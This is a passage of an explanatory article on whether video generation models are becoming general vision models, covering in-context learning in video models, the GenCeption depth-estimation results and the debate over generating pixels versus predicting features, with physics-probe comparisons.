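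Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that accepts images and answers in text, scored 96% on the original VPCT sketches. Contrary to the forecast, the general vision model for questions with short answers may be a language model. The forecast is more plausible for tasks where the answer is itself a picture or a movement, such as editing, outlining objects or showing a robot how to grip something.

The other DeepMind follow-up, from late 2026, is directly relevant to the comparison with GPT-3, which became known mainly for learning a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Video models are in-context learners* reports the same ability in Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, with no change to either model. Across many vision and reasoning tasks, errors fell steadily as the researchers supplied more worked examples. On one controlled task, combining examples with choosing the best of several attempts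 produced a larger gain than the two separate gains added together.

This strengthens the analogy with language models more than a further rise in zero-shot scores would, because they also showed this kind of ability on their way to becoming general. The examples supply some of the information that an instruction alone would otherwise have to provide, so the performance is not zero-shot. They may help the model infer the rule behind them, or just show it what form the answer should take. A test with deliberately wrong examples could help separate the two, because wrong answers can still show the right format.

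### Training a video model for perception

Veo 3 failed when Wiedemer and colleagues asked it for a depth map, a picture in which brightness or color shows how far away each point is. It could separate foreground from background but did not grade the distances in between, and it struggled to use the color scale they supplied. In July 2026, *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) showed that a video model can be trained to do this task very well.

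Researchers turned the open video model Wan 2.1 into a perception model called GenCeption. It receives the clean, compressed input video instead of noise, with the noise level set to zero, and produces the answer in a single pass. Wan's network estimates the noise minus the clean video (ε − x₀), so the researchers flip the sign of its output to bring it closer to a clean picture. A text instruction selects the task, and the model outputs the answer as an image, such as a grayscale depth map.

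GenCeption is not zero-shot, because the researchers trained it on examples with correct answers, for 15,000 steps in batches of 64 videos. Most of these examples were computer-generated clips of moving people. To train it to estimate depth, they used 8,080 videos, far fewer than the specialized models needed. The error below is the average gap between estimated and true distance, as a share of the true distance, across three standard tests.

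| Model | Videos in depth training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | about 3 million | 0.067 |
| GenCeption (largest version) | 8,080 | 0.071 |
| D4RT | about 1 million | 0.082 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.23 million | 0.096 |

The count leaves out the web-scale video that Wan had already learned from, but the comparison is meant to show what that earlier training contributes. When the researchers started the same network from random values, it learned almost nothing from the new examples, so most of what GenCeption needed to judge depth must have come from learning to generate video. Veo 3 may well contain similar information that an instruction fails to bring out, but Veo and Wan are different models, and nobody outside Google can retrain Veo to check.

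The evidence that video models are a good base for training is much stronger than the evidence for their zero-shot ability. Language processing went through the same stage before GPT-3, when developers took one pretrained model and fine-tuned it for each task. GenCeption goes somewhat further, since one version handles several tasks on request. That version's depth error works out at about 0.083, a little worse than the version trained for depth alone, while its separation of people from backgrounds improved. But when locating human joints in 3D was added to the training, performance on that task fell severely and some other tasks also got worse. GenCeption also needs much less computation than Wan, because it skips the 50 denoising steps that Wan normally takes. Its largest version processes 81 frames in about ten seconds on one of Google's AI chips.

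### The objection to generating pixels

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think that generating video is the wrong training objective. Their objection is that it rewards a model for producing every detail, such as each leaf on a tree, even though the movement of each leaf is largely unpredictable and rarely matters. This takes training effort away from learning more useful things, such as that the branch will hold a bird. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees. The Decoder reports that he sees Veo as a step toward a world model, meaning a model of how the world changes.

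LeCun proposes instead to predict a compact description of the scene and ignore the rest. V-JEPA, a family of models built on this idea, receives a video with parts masked out and predicts the internal features of those parts instead of their pixels (*Tracking Is Not Permanence*, 2026). Wu, Luo and colleagues give a related warning in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). They distinguish between frame-to-frame coherence in a video and a consistent world behind it, and they caution against inferring a consistent world from success on individual video tasks.

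On the whole, video generators do about as well as V-JEPA models on physics tests, which is evidence against the view that generating pixels is a dead end for understanding. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* cites scores of 87.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4% for the generator Cosmos-Predict1 on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested models on the harder IntPhys 2 using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Three video generators and four models that do not generate video all scored between roughly 55% and 68%, with neither group clearly ahead. Probes on the compressed video alone did no better than chance, so the generators' networks must have computed the physical information.

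This is the best answer to the objection, but it has limits. Scores of 55% to 68% are not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the two approaches perform similarly on the harder test, but neither does well. Results also depend on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found on another test that simple probes recovered little from V-JEPA or from the generator LTX-Video, while more powerful probes recovered much more from both. However, a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself rather than extract it from the model. And a generator that encodes the right physics can still produce a video in which a hand passes through glass, which doesn't help someone who needs an accurate video.

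GenCeption also compared the two approaches on depth estimation. After training on the same 7,500 videos, V-JEPA had an average error of 0.281 and the smaller version of Wan had 0.122. However, the V-JEPA model was the 2024 version, which is about half the size of that Wan model. Depth estimation also suits a model trained to produce pixels, because a depth map needs a value for every pixel. The results rule out the strong claim that a generator cannot learn useful things about the physical world. They don't settle LeCun's argument about efficiency, because the models in these comparisons also differ in size and in the videos they first learned from.
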